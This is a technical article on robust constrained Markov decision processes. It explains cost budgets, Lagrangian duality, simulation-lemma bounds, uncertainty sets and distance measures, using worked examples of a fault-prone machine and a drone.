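# Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes: Keeping Cost Limits When the Environment Changes

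## Cost limits in sequential decisions, and why they can fail after deployment

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step, collects reward, and must keep the expected total of some cost under a limit. The cost might be the number of times a robot collides, the battery charge a drone uses, or the number of faults in a machine. In the robust version of the model, the limit must also hold when the environment differs from the one the agent trained in.

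Robust constrained Markov decision processes combine two older subjects, cost limits and uncertainty about the environment. Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for cost limits in a known environment. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) says that work on environments the designer knows only roughly has been an active field since the mid-2000s. The practical reason for combining the two, given in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024), is that a policy that met its cost limits in training can easily break them in the real environment, because the real environment differs from the training one.

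### Markov decision processes with a budget

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and transition probabilities. At every step the agent observes the current state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It earns $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The transition model $P$ has one row for each state-action pair, containing the probabilities of all possible next states. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, which usually assigns each action a probability in each state.

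The agent's objective is the discounted return, the expected sum of rewards with later rewards counting for less:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the fact that discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to ending a run after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. Such a run lasts 10 steps on average at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. The discounted total of a signal that never exceeds 1 per step is therefore at most 10 and 100, respectively.

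A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, between 0 and some maximum $c_{\max}$. Its expected discounted total $C(\pi,P)$ has the same form as the return, and a budget $b$ caps it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi,P_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi,P_0)\le b.$$

$P_0$ is the nominal model, usually a simulator or an estimate from data. The objective and the limit both refer only to $P_0$. The limit applies to the mean cost over many runs, so single runs may have costs far above $b$.

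An engineer can specify a cost budget directly as a constraint. The alternative is to subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, but then the engineer has to choose the penalty's weight. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that no straightforward relation connects this weight to the cost of the resulting policy, so tuning it can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

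### A machine with a fast and a safe setting

Suppose a machine has one working state and two actions. The "fast" action gives a reward of 1 per step and causes a fault with probability 0.05. Each fault incurs an immediate cost of 1, and the machine then continues as before. The "safe" action has no reward or cost. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $b=0.25$.

With a single state, a policy is a number $x$, the probability of choosing fast. Its return is $x/(1-0.9)=10x$ and its cost is $0.05x/(1-0.9)=0.5x$. The budget allows $x$ up to 0.5, and reward grows with $x$, so the best policy runs fast half the time, with reward 5 and cost exactly 0.25. If the discount is read as a 0.1 chance that the run ends after each step, a run lasts ten steps on average, five of them fast. Each fast step has a one in twenty chance of a fault, so a run has a quarter of a fault on average.

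If the real fault rate is instead 0.10, the same policy has a cost of $0.5\times0.10\times10=0.50$, twice the budget. Its reward is still 5, so an operator who watches only the reward gets no warning.

### Why the constrained problem is linear

The problem looks much harder with more than one state. Grand-Clément gives a five-state MDP where the return from the starting state contains products of the probabilities that the policy assigns at successive states. Longer chains produce higher-order products, and the return need not be a concave function of the policy, so the usual guarantees of convex optimisation do not apply.

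A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\mu(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Return and cost are then weighted sums, $R=\sum\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and $C=\sum\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, both linear in $\mu$. The numbers $\mu(s,a)$ cannot be arbitrary. They must be non-negative and satisfy a flow equation in every state $s'$, with $p_0$ as the distribution of the starting state:

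$$\sum_a\mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a).$$

The left side is the discounted time spent in $s'$, and the right side is the chance of starting there plus the inflow from everywhere else. These equations are also linear, and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that they are necessary and sufficient for $\mu$ to come from some policy. That policy is $\pi(a\mid s)=\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is therefore a linear programme, which standard solvers handle exactly.

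For the machine, the flow equation is $\mu_{\text{fast}}+\mu_{\text{safe}}=1+0.9\,(\mu_{\text{fast}}+\mu_{\text{safe}})$, so $\mu_{\text{fast}}+\mu_{\text{safe}}=10$. The programme maximises $\mu_{\text{fast}}$ subject to $0.05\,\mu_{\text{fast}}\le0.25$, which gives $\mu_{\text{fast}}=5$.

The geometry explains why the best policy randomises. The valid occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Without a budget, some corner is optimal. A budget cuts off part of the polytope, so the optimum can lie partway along an edge between two corners, where the policy is randomised. For the machine, the corners are "always fast", which has a cost of 0.50 and exceeds the budget, and "always safe", which earns no reward.

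### Putting a price on cost

The most common way to solve a CMDP moves the budget into the objective. For a number $\lambda\ge0$, the Lagrange multiplier, define

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi,P_0)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi,P_0)-b\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of cost above the budget and the bonus for each unit below it. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, which any MDP method can solve. The maximum, $d(\lambda)$, is never below the constrained optimum, because for any policy within the budget, $L$ is at least the policy's reward. Strong duality means that the smallest value of $d(\lambda)$ equals the constrained optimum.

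Paternain and colleagues proved strong duality for CMDPs with continuous states and actions, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). Their proof relies on the linearity above. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies under two different budgets, the result is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose cost and reward are the averages of the original two. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, and this concavity together with Slater's condition makes the duality gap zero.

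When states and actions are finite, linear programming gives strong duality if any policy meets the budget. Slack, the gap $\zeta$ between the budget and the lowest cost any policy can achieve, still matters because it keeps the optimal Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ bounded. In the machine example, $d(\lambda)=0.25\lambda+\max(0,\,10-0.5\lambda)$ has its minimum at $\lambda=20$, where its value is 5, the same as the constrained optimum. If the budget were 0, every multiplier from 20 upwards would be optimal. In general, with rewards between 0 and 1 and positive slack, some optimal multiplier is at most $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) constructs hard instances in which an error in the cost value grows by a factor of the same order, so small errors about cost matter most when the budget is tight.

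Primal-dual algorithms improve the policy under the current Lagrange multiplier, which is the penalty per unit of cost. They raise the multiplier while the cost is over budget and lower it otherwise. In the machine example, the best response is always fast at a multiplier of 19 and always safe at 21, while at exactly 20 every policy ties. Because the correct multiplier alone doesn't pick out the "half the time" policy, these methods often average over the policies they pass through. The approach relies on strong duality, which can fail when the model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a worked example in which the duality gap is zero with a single model and positive with several. A later section covers this problem.

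### The optimum leaves no margin

A cost limit binds when the policy with the highest reward overall would break it. Every optimal policy of the CMDP then uses the whole budget. To see why, suppose an optimal policy had some budget left over. Mixing its occupancy measure with a small enough share of the unrestricted best policy's occupancy measure would raise the reward and keep the cost within the budget, so the original policy could not have been optimal. This is an instance of complementary slackness, the general fact that either the multiplier on a limit is zero or the budget is fully used. *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (2021) relies on complementary slackness to bound constraint violations.

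Model error is a particular problem under cost constraints because a policy whose cost is right at the limit under $P_0$ exceeds that limit under any model in which its cost is even slightly higher. A better optimiser only brings the policy's cost under $P_0$ closer to the limit.

Designers can leave a margin by training against a smaller budget. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) tightens the limit slightly to cancel the error that a primal-dual algorithm leaves after finitely many steps. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) plans with $b-\Delta$ in place of $b$ when a policy computed from an estimated model has to meet the limit strictly. For the machine, a training budget of 0.125 would bring the cost at a fault rate of 0.10 down to exactly 0.25. It would also halve the reward, to 2.5, matching the predicted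 loss of 20 per unit of margin. But a designer would choose 0.125 only if they already suspected that the fault rate could be 0.10. The margins in both papers cover errors whose size the analysis can bound, not a simulator that is wrong by an unknown amount.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Simulators are the best-documented source of such failures. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained controllers for a remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, entirely in simulation, then ran them on the hardware, five times for the car and ten for the robot. The comparison method was domain randomisation, the usual tool in robotics, which trains across many simulated variants with different physical parameters and keeps the *average* cost within the budget. Its policies met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real systems. A handful of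 trials on two machines is too few to show how often this happens, but the result is what one would expect, because simulators omit things and an average hides the bad variants. If half of the simulated machines had a fault rate of 0.02 and half 0.08, running fast half the time would cost 0.25 on average and 0.40 on the worse half.

A model learned from data has estimation error. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe controllers for the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Neural networks predicted energy use and 24 quantities subject to limits, using roughly 10,000 data points a month. The limits applied to the highest or lowest sensor reading over a time window rather than to a discounted total. The controller discarded every action whose predicted reading, plus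 a margin for disagreement among the networks, went over a limit. The designers say this satisfies the limits if the prediction model is correct, and they made manual adjustments where necessary.

A modest amount of data can substantially underestimate the fault rate. Suppose an engineer logs 20 fast steps on the machine and the true fault rate is 0.10. There is a 39% chance of seeing at most one fault, and so of estimating the rate at 0.05 or less. Optimisation makes this worse because it favours settings whose costs are underestimated. Suppose the machine has ten different fast settings, each with a true fault rate of 0.10 and 20 logged steps. There is a 73% chance that at least one of them shows no faults. The optimiser will pick such a setting and use it at every step, at an estimated cost of 0 and a real cost of 1.0, which is four times the budget.

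A model that was once accurate can become wrong through wear and drift. Luo and colleagues report both in their buildings, where equipment condition, weather and cooling load change over time. A worn chiller no longer responds to a setpoint as it did in last year's data. Demand can also drift, because cooling load in a commercial building can shift often with the number of people inside, whereas demand in Google's data centres is fairly steady. Their controller corrected for such changes by retraining every day on all the data so far, which a policy that stays fixed after deployment cannot do.

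Other agents are the remaining source of change, and the evidence for them is weaker. Sun and colleagues list adversarial attacks alongside changing environments and simulator error but don't document an incident. Their motivating example is a search-and-rescue drone that has to return to charge before its battery runs out. An opponent who interferes with navigation could make each return flight longer, so that the drone exceeds a battery limit it met in training. Unlike wear, an opponent can look for the change that does the most harm.

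### How far the cost can move

Let two transition models differ in each row by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one row into the other. Follow a fixed policy in both. The cost still to come, from any state, lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the next-state probability therefore changes the expected future cost by at most $\gamma\varepsilon c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in one step. The same error can recur at every later step, discounted by $\gamma$ each time, and summing the series gives a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$:

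$$\big|C(\pi,P)-C(\pi,P_0)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is a form of the simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning theory. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and costs between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 at $\gamma=0.9$. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost no guarantee.

The second figure is about twice the true worst case. Lobel and Parr observe that the derivation misplaces a further $\varepsilon$ of probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. By tracking how much the two state distributions still overlap, they derive an exact worst case of $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ for costs in [0,1]. With an error of $\varepsilon=0.01$ per row, that is about 0.83 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 49.7 at $\gamma=0.99$. A two-state system attains this worst case. In the nominal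 model, the system stays in a harmless state forever, at cost 0. In the real one, it moves with probability 0.01 per step into a state that costs 1 per step and has no exit. At $\gamma=0.99$, its expected cost is 49.7, about half the maximum possible.

The bound assumes that the expected cost of each state and action is the same in both models. The fast/safe machine needs one more term because the cost of a fault is incurred in the same step, so the expected cost of a fast step rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Lobel and Parr's statement of the lemma includes this term, which is the per-step error in expected cost divided by $1-\gamma$. For a policy that is fast half the time, the term is $0.025/0.1=0.25$, which equals the overrun in the example.

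Both formulas ignore which states the policy visits. As and colleagues prove a finer bound, in which the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus $\gamma L_C/(1-\gamma)$ times the average distance between simulated and real transitions. This distance is averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, and $L_C$ measures how steeply the future cost changes from one state to a nearby one. Simulator errors therefore matter only in regions the policy visits, and they can add a lot where $L_C$ is large, such as next to a cliff edge. Neither $L_C$ nor the distance is available without data from the real system, so a designer who has only the simulator must assume something about how far reality may differ from it. The tests described later, which deliberately change the simulated dynamics, use an assumption chosen by hand. The robust constrained problem includes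 the assumption in the cost limit by requiring the budget to hold under every model in a set.

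## Uncertainty sets: describing how the real environment may differ

An uncertainty set $U$ is a collection of transition models, chosen in the hope that the real environment is one of them. For a policy $\pi$, the number to compare with the budget is the worst-case cost

$$C_U(\pi)=\max_{P\in U}C(\pi,P),$$

and the policy is feasible if $C_U(\pi)\le b$. The limit protects the real system only if the real model belongs to $U$, so the guarantee is worth no more than the designer's choice of set. That choice also decides whether anyone can compute the maximum.

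### Lists and balls

The simplest uncertainty set is a finite list. An engineer might have one simulator of a machine with new parts and another of the same machine with worn parts, and set $U=\{P_1,P_2\}$. To find a policy's worst-case cost, the engineer evaluates the policy under $P_1$ and $P_2$ and takes the larger cost.

More often, the designer starts from the nominal model $P_0$ and lets each row vary within some distance of its nominal value. In a basic version from Grand-Clément, every transition probability may differ from its estimate by at most $\varepsilon$. The designer can make $\varepsilon$ smaller for transitions with more observations. For the machine of the previous section, $\varepsilon=0.05$ allows any fault rate from 0 to 0.10, so the set includes the doubled rate at which the cost exceeded the budget.

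An uncertainty set can also contain several possible reward or cost functions. Grand-Clément calls uncertain rewards somewhat easier than uncertain transitions. Here, the cost function is known and only the transitions vary.

### Which rows can go wrong together

A transition model has one row for each state-action pair, and the worst-case cost depends on whether the uncertainty set $U$ allows all the rows to be bad at once. We can think of the worst case as the choice of an adversary who knows the policy and picks the model in $U$ that makes the policy's cost highest. Rectangularity is the assumption that the adversary can choose some rows without restricting its choice of others.

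An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it has a separate set of allowed rows $U_{s,a}$ for each state and action, and every combination of allowed rows is an allowed model. Putting a ball of radius $\rho$ around every row gives such a set. Suppose a drone flies north and then back south, and a headwind on either leg drains one unit of battery. The wind comes from the north with probability $w$, which is between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise from the south. The chance of a headwind is $w$ on the way out and $1-w$ on the way back, so the expected number of headwinds per trip is 1 for every $w$. An (s,a)-rectangular set drops this link between the legs, so the adversary can choose a headwind probability of 0.8 for both, which raises the worst-case expected number to 1.6.

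An s-rectangular set keeps the links between actions in the same state and drops the links between states. The difference matters when a policy randomises. Suppose a robot at a junction can go left or right, exactly one corridor is blocked, and nobody knows which. Under an s-rectangular set, the adversary can block either corridor but not both, so a robot that flips a coin meets a blocked corridor half the time. Under an (s,a)-rectangular set, both can be blocked, and the coin doesn't help. Grand-Clément proves the general version for robust problems without a budget. Some optimal policy is deterministic when the set is (s,a)-rectangular, whereas an s-rectangular set can require randomisation. (A budget can make randomisation necessary in either case, as the machine showed.)

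An r-rectangular set links rows across the whole model through a small number of shared components, called factors:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i(s').$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known and sum to 1 for each state and action. The adversary chooses each factor $w_i$, a distribution over next states, from its own set $W_i$. For example, a warehouse robot might lose its grip with a known probability that depends on its speed and position, and then drop its load, hit a shelf or recover. The adversary can change the odds of those three outcomes, but they must be the same everywhere in the warehouse. With one factor per state-action pair, this form includes every (s,a)-rectangular set. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that neither the s-rectangular nor the r-rectangular class contains the other, and that both arose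 because (s,a)-rectangular sets can make policies overly cautious. A later section measures how much that caution reduces reward.

### Why some worst cases are too hard to compute

Without rectangularity, finding the worst-case cost of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the problem's size. Grand-Clément presents a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors, based on the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed tour of a graph that visits each vertex exactly once. Restated for costs, the proof works as follows.

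In one example, the states are the $n$ vertices of a graph, and there is only one action, so the policy has nothing to decide. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities that follow the edges of the graph, provided that the probabilities of moving *into* each state also add up to 1. Every step costs 1 except steps spent in the starting state, which are free, so the adversary tries to keep the system away from that state for as long as possible.

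The condition on incoming probabilities limits how long that can be, because it forces the average return time to be at most $n$ steps. The total cost can therefore never exceed

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}},$$

and it reaches this value only if the system returns after exactly $n$ steps every time. That is possible exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. A fast method for computing worst-case cost would therefore also be a fast method for finding out whether such cycles exist, a problem that is known to be NP-hard. Kitamura and colleagues cite earlier work by Wiesemann and others showing that even an approximate answer is NP-hard in general.

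The set in this proof is a convex polytope, but the problem is still hard because the condition on incoming probabilities ties every row to every other. A large number of models does not by itself make the problem hard. If each of 20 rows has two possible versions, chosen independently, there are 1,048,576 models, but the set is rectangular and the adversary makes only 20 separate choices. A list of two whole models is easy to check one by one, but as Kitamura and colleagues note, the usual dynamic programming methods generally don't apply to it. Those methods choose the worst row in each state, so they can combine a row from $P_1$ with a row from $P_2$ into a model that is not on the list.

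### The robust Bellman equation

With rectangularity, the worst-case cost satisfies a simple recursive equation. Let $V(s)$ be the worst-case cost still to come from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. For an (s,a)-rectangular set,

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

This is the ordinary equation for the cost of a policy, with the nominal row replaced by the worst allowed row. Computing the right-hand side once for a state and action is called a backup. For an s-rectangular set, the maximum moves outside the sum over actions, because the adversary chooses all the rows of a state together. If the cost depends on the next state, as it does when a fault's cost is counted immediately, it goes inside the maximum. The equation for worst-case reward uses a minimum instead of the maximum, and the worst row for reward may differ from the worst row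 for cost.

Grand-Clément derives the equation by treating the adversary as the agent of a second MDP. This MDP has the same states, its actions in each state are the allowed rows, and its reward is the cost. Under rectangularity, its deterministic policies are exactly the models in $U$. Finding the worst model is therefore an ordinary planning problem, and the equation above is its optimality condition.

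We can solve the equation by starting with any guess for $V$ and repeatedly replacing it with the value of the right-hand side. If two guesses differ by at most $\Delta$ in every state, then for any row $p$ their expected future costs also differ by at most $\Delta$, and so do the maxima over $p$. Discounting reduces this bound to $\gamma\Delta$, and averaging over actions can't increase it. Each sweep over the states therefore multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, and the guesses converge to a single solution. With costs between 0 and 1, a starting guess of 0 and a target error of 0.01, this takes at most 66 sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 917 at $\gamma=0.99$.

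The solution $V$ is the worst-case cost for two reasons. First, no model in $U$ gives a cost above $V$, because at every step the equation uses a row at least as bad as the model's. Second, the rows that attain the maxima in the different states together form a model in $U$, and its cost is exactly $V$. Only the second reason needs rectangularity. On a non-rectangular set, the same calculation still converges, but to the worst-case cost over the smallest rectangular set that contains $U$. This value is never too low, so if it is within the budget, the policy meets the budget under every model in $U$. But it can be much too high, as with the 1.6 headwinds in the drone example.

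### One fixed model, or a new one at every step

In the definition of worst-case cost, the adversary chooses one model, which stays fixed for the whole run. But wear, weather and opponents can change the environment during a run, so *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) defines the worst case over sequences of models, where each step can use a different member of $U$.

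Both definitions give the same number when the set is (s,a)- or s-rectangular and the policy depends only on the current state. The adversary's problem is then an ordinary discounted MDP, in which it gains nothing by acting differently on different visits to the same state. A limit that holds for every fixed model in a rectangular set therefore also holds if the environment drifts within that set.

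When the set is not rectangular, the worst-case cost can be much higher if the adversary can change models at each step than if it must keep one. Grand-Clément gives an example for rewards, restated here for costs. A system has two positions, and each change of position costs 1. Model A sends the system to position 1 from anywhere, model B sends it to position 2, and the set contains A, B and every mixture of the two. Starting from position 1, an adversary that alternates between B and A forces a change at every step, for a total cost of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$. If the adversary must keep one mixture, the probability of a change is at most one half at each step after the first, and the highest total is about 5.01. The drone's 1.6 headwinds have the same explanation, since 1.6 would be correct if the wind could reverse between the two legs.

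Whether the model can change also affects how much memory helps an agent. Suppose an agent faces the same two doors every second step. One leads to a state with cost 1 and the other to a state with cost 0, and the two models in the set differ only in which door leads to which state. Without memory, the best policy is to flip a coin each time, which has a worst-case cost of 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. With memory, the agent can flip a coin once, see where the door leads, and choose correctly from then on, which lowers the worst-case cost to 0.45. If the adversary can swap the doors at every visit, memory doesn't help. This example is also Grand-Clément's, converted to costs.

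Domain randomisation, the training method from the previous section, draws a model at random for each run. Grand-Clément considers the related case where a new model is drawn independently at every step, from a distribution that the designer knows only roughly. If the draws for different states are also independent, only the mean of that distribution affects the expected total, so the problem is the same as a robust problem over the set of possible means. This equivalence doesn't hold when the model is drawn once per run, where finding the policy with the best average performance across even two known models is NP-hard.

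### Five ways to measure distance

A ball around a row needs a measure of distance. Let $q$ be the nominal row for some state and action, $p$ another possible row, $\rho$ the radius, and $V$ the worst-case cost still to come from each next state. Each backup needs the highest expected future cost that the ball allows, which we can write as

$$\sigma(V)=\max_{p\in U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s').$$

The formulas below, which follow from standard convex duality, reduce this maximum over whole rows to a closed form or a search over a single number.

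**Contamination.** In an R-contamination set, the next state comes from the nominal row with probability $1-\rho$ and from an arbitrary distribution with probability $\rho$. The adversary puts all of the arbitrary part on the most costly state, so

$$\sigma(V)=(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_q[V]+\rho\max_{s'}V(s').$$

**Total variation.** In symbols, the total variation distance from the previous section is $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-q(s')|$. The adversary takes a share $\rho$ of the probability from the next states with the lowest future cost and moves it to the state with the highest:

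$$\sigma(V)=\rho\max_{s'}V(s')+\min_{\eta}\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta+\mathbb{E}_q\big[\max(V-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the threshold below which the adversary removes probability. In practice, sorting the next states by $V$ gives the same answer. Contamination by $\rho$ moves at most a share $\rho$ of the probability, so a contamination set lies inside the total variation ball of the same radius.

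**Wasserstein.** The Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far the probability moves. Given a distance $d$ between states, it is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn $q$ into $p$. The worst case is

$$\sigma(V)=\min_{\tau\ge0}\Big\{\tau\rho+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}\Big[\max_{y}\big(V(y)-\tau\,d(s',y)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a penalty per unit of distance, and the inner maximum is attained at the most damaging state $y$ to move to, given that penalty. If $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then with $\tau=L$ no move raises $V$ by more than its penalty, so $\sigma(V)\le\mathbb{E}_q[V]+L\rho$. The bound by As and colleagues in the previous section has the same structure.

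**Kullback-Leibler (KL).** The KL divergence is $D(p\|q)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}$. It measures how much the adversary has changed the odds of the outcomes. To derive the formula, put a price $\beta>0$ on divergence above the radius and maximise

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')-\beta\big(D(p\|q)-\rho\big)$$

over all probability distributions $p$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(s')$ to zero, with a multiplier $\nu$ for the condition that probabilities add up to 1, gives $V(s')-\beta\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}-\beta-\nu=0$. Solving for $p$ gives

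$$p(s')=\frac{q(s')\,e^{V(s')/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_q[e^{V/\beta}]}.$$

The worst row therefore multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that grows exponentially with future cost. Substituting this back, the terms in $V$ cancel and leave $\beta\rho+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_q[e^{V/\beta}]$. The best price is the one that makes this bound smallest:

$$\sigma(V)=\min_{\beta>0}\Big\{\beta\rho+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{V/\beta}\big]\Big\}.$$

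The bound is exact because the KL ball is convex and, for $\rho>0$, the nominal row lies strictly inside it. The maximum can therefore be found by searching over one variable instead of one per state.

**Chi-squared (χ²).** The χ² distance is $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-q(s'))^2/q(s')$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the increase in expected cost by the square root of the distance times the standard deviation of $V$ under $q$, which gives

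$$\sigma(V)=\mathbb{E}_q[V]+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_q(V)}.$$

This is exact when the row that attains it has no negative entries, which holds for small radii. For larger radii, the right-hand side is too high, and the exact value is $\min_\eta\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_q[\max(V-\eta,0)^2]}\}$.

### What nominal samples can estimate

A simulator usually provides only next states sampled from $q$, not the transition probabilities themselves. Every formula above is written in terms of $q$ and $V$, so none of the uncertainty sets requires samples from the other models in the ball. The sets differ in what else they require.

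The contamination set is the easiest to estimate from samples. One sampled next state $s'$ gives the estimate $(1-\rho)V(s')+\rho\max V$, which is correct on average. Wang and colleagues use this set in an algorithm that learns from a single stream of experience without building a transition model. The formulas for the other four sets contain a minimum, a logarithm or a square root of an average, so replacing the true average with a sample average gives an estimate that is too low on average, although the error shrinks as samples accumulate. Underestimating is dangerous for a cost limit because it makes the policy look safer than it is.

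With contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets, the designer also needs the future cost of states that the simulator may never reach from the current state and action. The designer has to start the simulator in those states or replace their future cost with the upper bound $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. KL and χ² balls are more convenient because they require only the future cost of states that appear in the samples, but the next example shows a drawback.

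### One backup, and the failures that never appear

Suppose an action causes a fault with nominal probability 0.05, and the future cost is 1 after a fault and 0 otherwise, so the nominal expected future cost is 0.05. With a total variation radius of 0.05, the adversary moves 0.05 of probability from "no fault" to "fault", and the worst case is 0.10. Contamination of 0.05 gives $0.95\times0.05+0.05=0.0975$, which is slightly lower because some of the 5% of runs it replaces would have had a fault anyway. A Wasserstein radius of 0.05 also gives 0.10 if the two next states are one unit apart. If they are five units apart, the same radius lets only a fifth as much probability move, and the worst case is 0.06.

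To reach 0.10 with a KL ball, the radius has to be

$$0.10\log\frac{0.10}{0.05}+0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.95}\approx0.021.$$

For χ², the variance of the future cost is $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$, so the radius has to be $0.05^2/0.0475\approx0.053$. A radius is therefore only meaningful with its distance measure, since a KL radius of 0.05 and a total variation radius of 0.05 describe quite different sets.

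At a nominal fault probability of 0.05, we can make the five sets agree almost exactly. Keeping the same radii and changing the nominal probability separates them:

| Set and radius | Worst case at nominal 0.05 | At nominal 0.001 | At nominal 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.051 | 0.05 |
| Total variation, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein, 0.05, states one unit apart | 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.05 |
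| KL, 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0 |
| χ², 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0 |

If the nominal probability of a fault is 0, KL and χ² balls leave it at 0 whatever the radius. Both formulas divide by $q(s')$, so a row that gives any probability to an outcome with $q(s')=0$ is infinitely far from the nominal row. This is called the support problem. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes that it gives positive probability, and no model in these balls gives positive probability to an outcome outside the nominal support. A robust guarantee built on these balls therefore does not cover failures that the simulator never produces.

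The two-state system from Lobel and Parr shows how much this can matter over a long run. The probability of moving into the costly state is 0 in the nominal model and 0.01 in the real one. A total variation ball of radius 0.01 contains the real model, and at $\gamma=0.99$ it gives the correct worst-case cost of 49.7. A KL ball gives a worst-case cost of 0, even with a radius of a million.

Limited data can cause the same problem when the true probability is not 0. Among the ten fast settings of the previous section, the optimiser favours any with no faults in its 20 logged steps, because its estimated cost is 0. A KL or χ² ball around that estimate also gives a worst-case cost of 0, so the robust calculation does not correct the error that led to the optimiser's choice. One remedy is to smooth the estimate before building the ball. Adding one imaginary fault and one imaginary fault-free step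 to the 20 logged steps gives an estimated fault rate of 1/22, or about 0.045, and a KL radius of 0.021 then gives a worst case of about 0.094.

Total variation and contamination have the opposite weakness, since they allow physically impossible transitions. If the machine's designer puts a total variation radius of 0.05 on every row, the safe setting can also cause a fault in 5% of steps. Always running safe then has a worst-case cost of $0.05\times10=0.50$, twice the budget, and no policy is feasible. A KL ball would keep the safe setting's fault probability at 0, which is right if that setting can't cause faults. The designer can get the same result with total variation by setting the radius to 0 on the safe row and 0.05 on the fast one. This requires knowing which failures are impossible and which are only missing from the simulator, and the designer can't learn that from the simulator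 or its samples.

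## What the robust constrained problem guarantees

A robust constrained MDP (RCMDP) has the same objective and the same kind of limit as a constrained MDP, but it evaluates both over the whole uncertainty set $U$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in U}R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in U}C(\pi,P)\le b.$$

Two groups published versions of this problem in 2020: Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, and Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. The largest cost over $U$ is at most $b$ exactly when every model's cost is at most $b$, so the constraint is the same as

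$$C(\pi,P)\le b\quad\text{for every }P\in U.$$

If the real environment is in $U$, the policy's expected total cost there is at most $b$, and its expected reward is at least its worst-case reward over $U$. Both expectations are averages over many runs and over a stated distribution of starting states. For example, a policy meets a budget of 0.25 if its expected cost is 0 from one starting state and 0.50 from another, and the two are equally likely.

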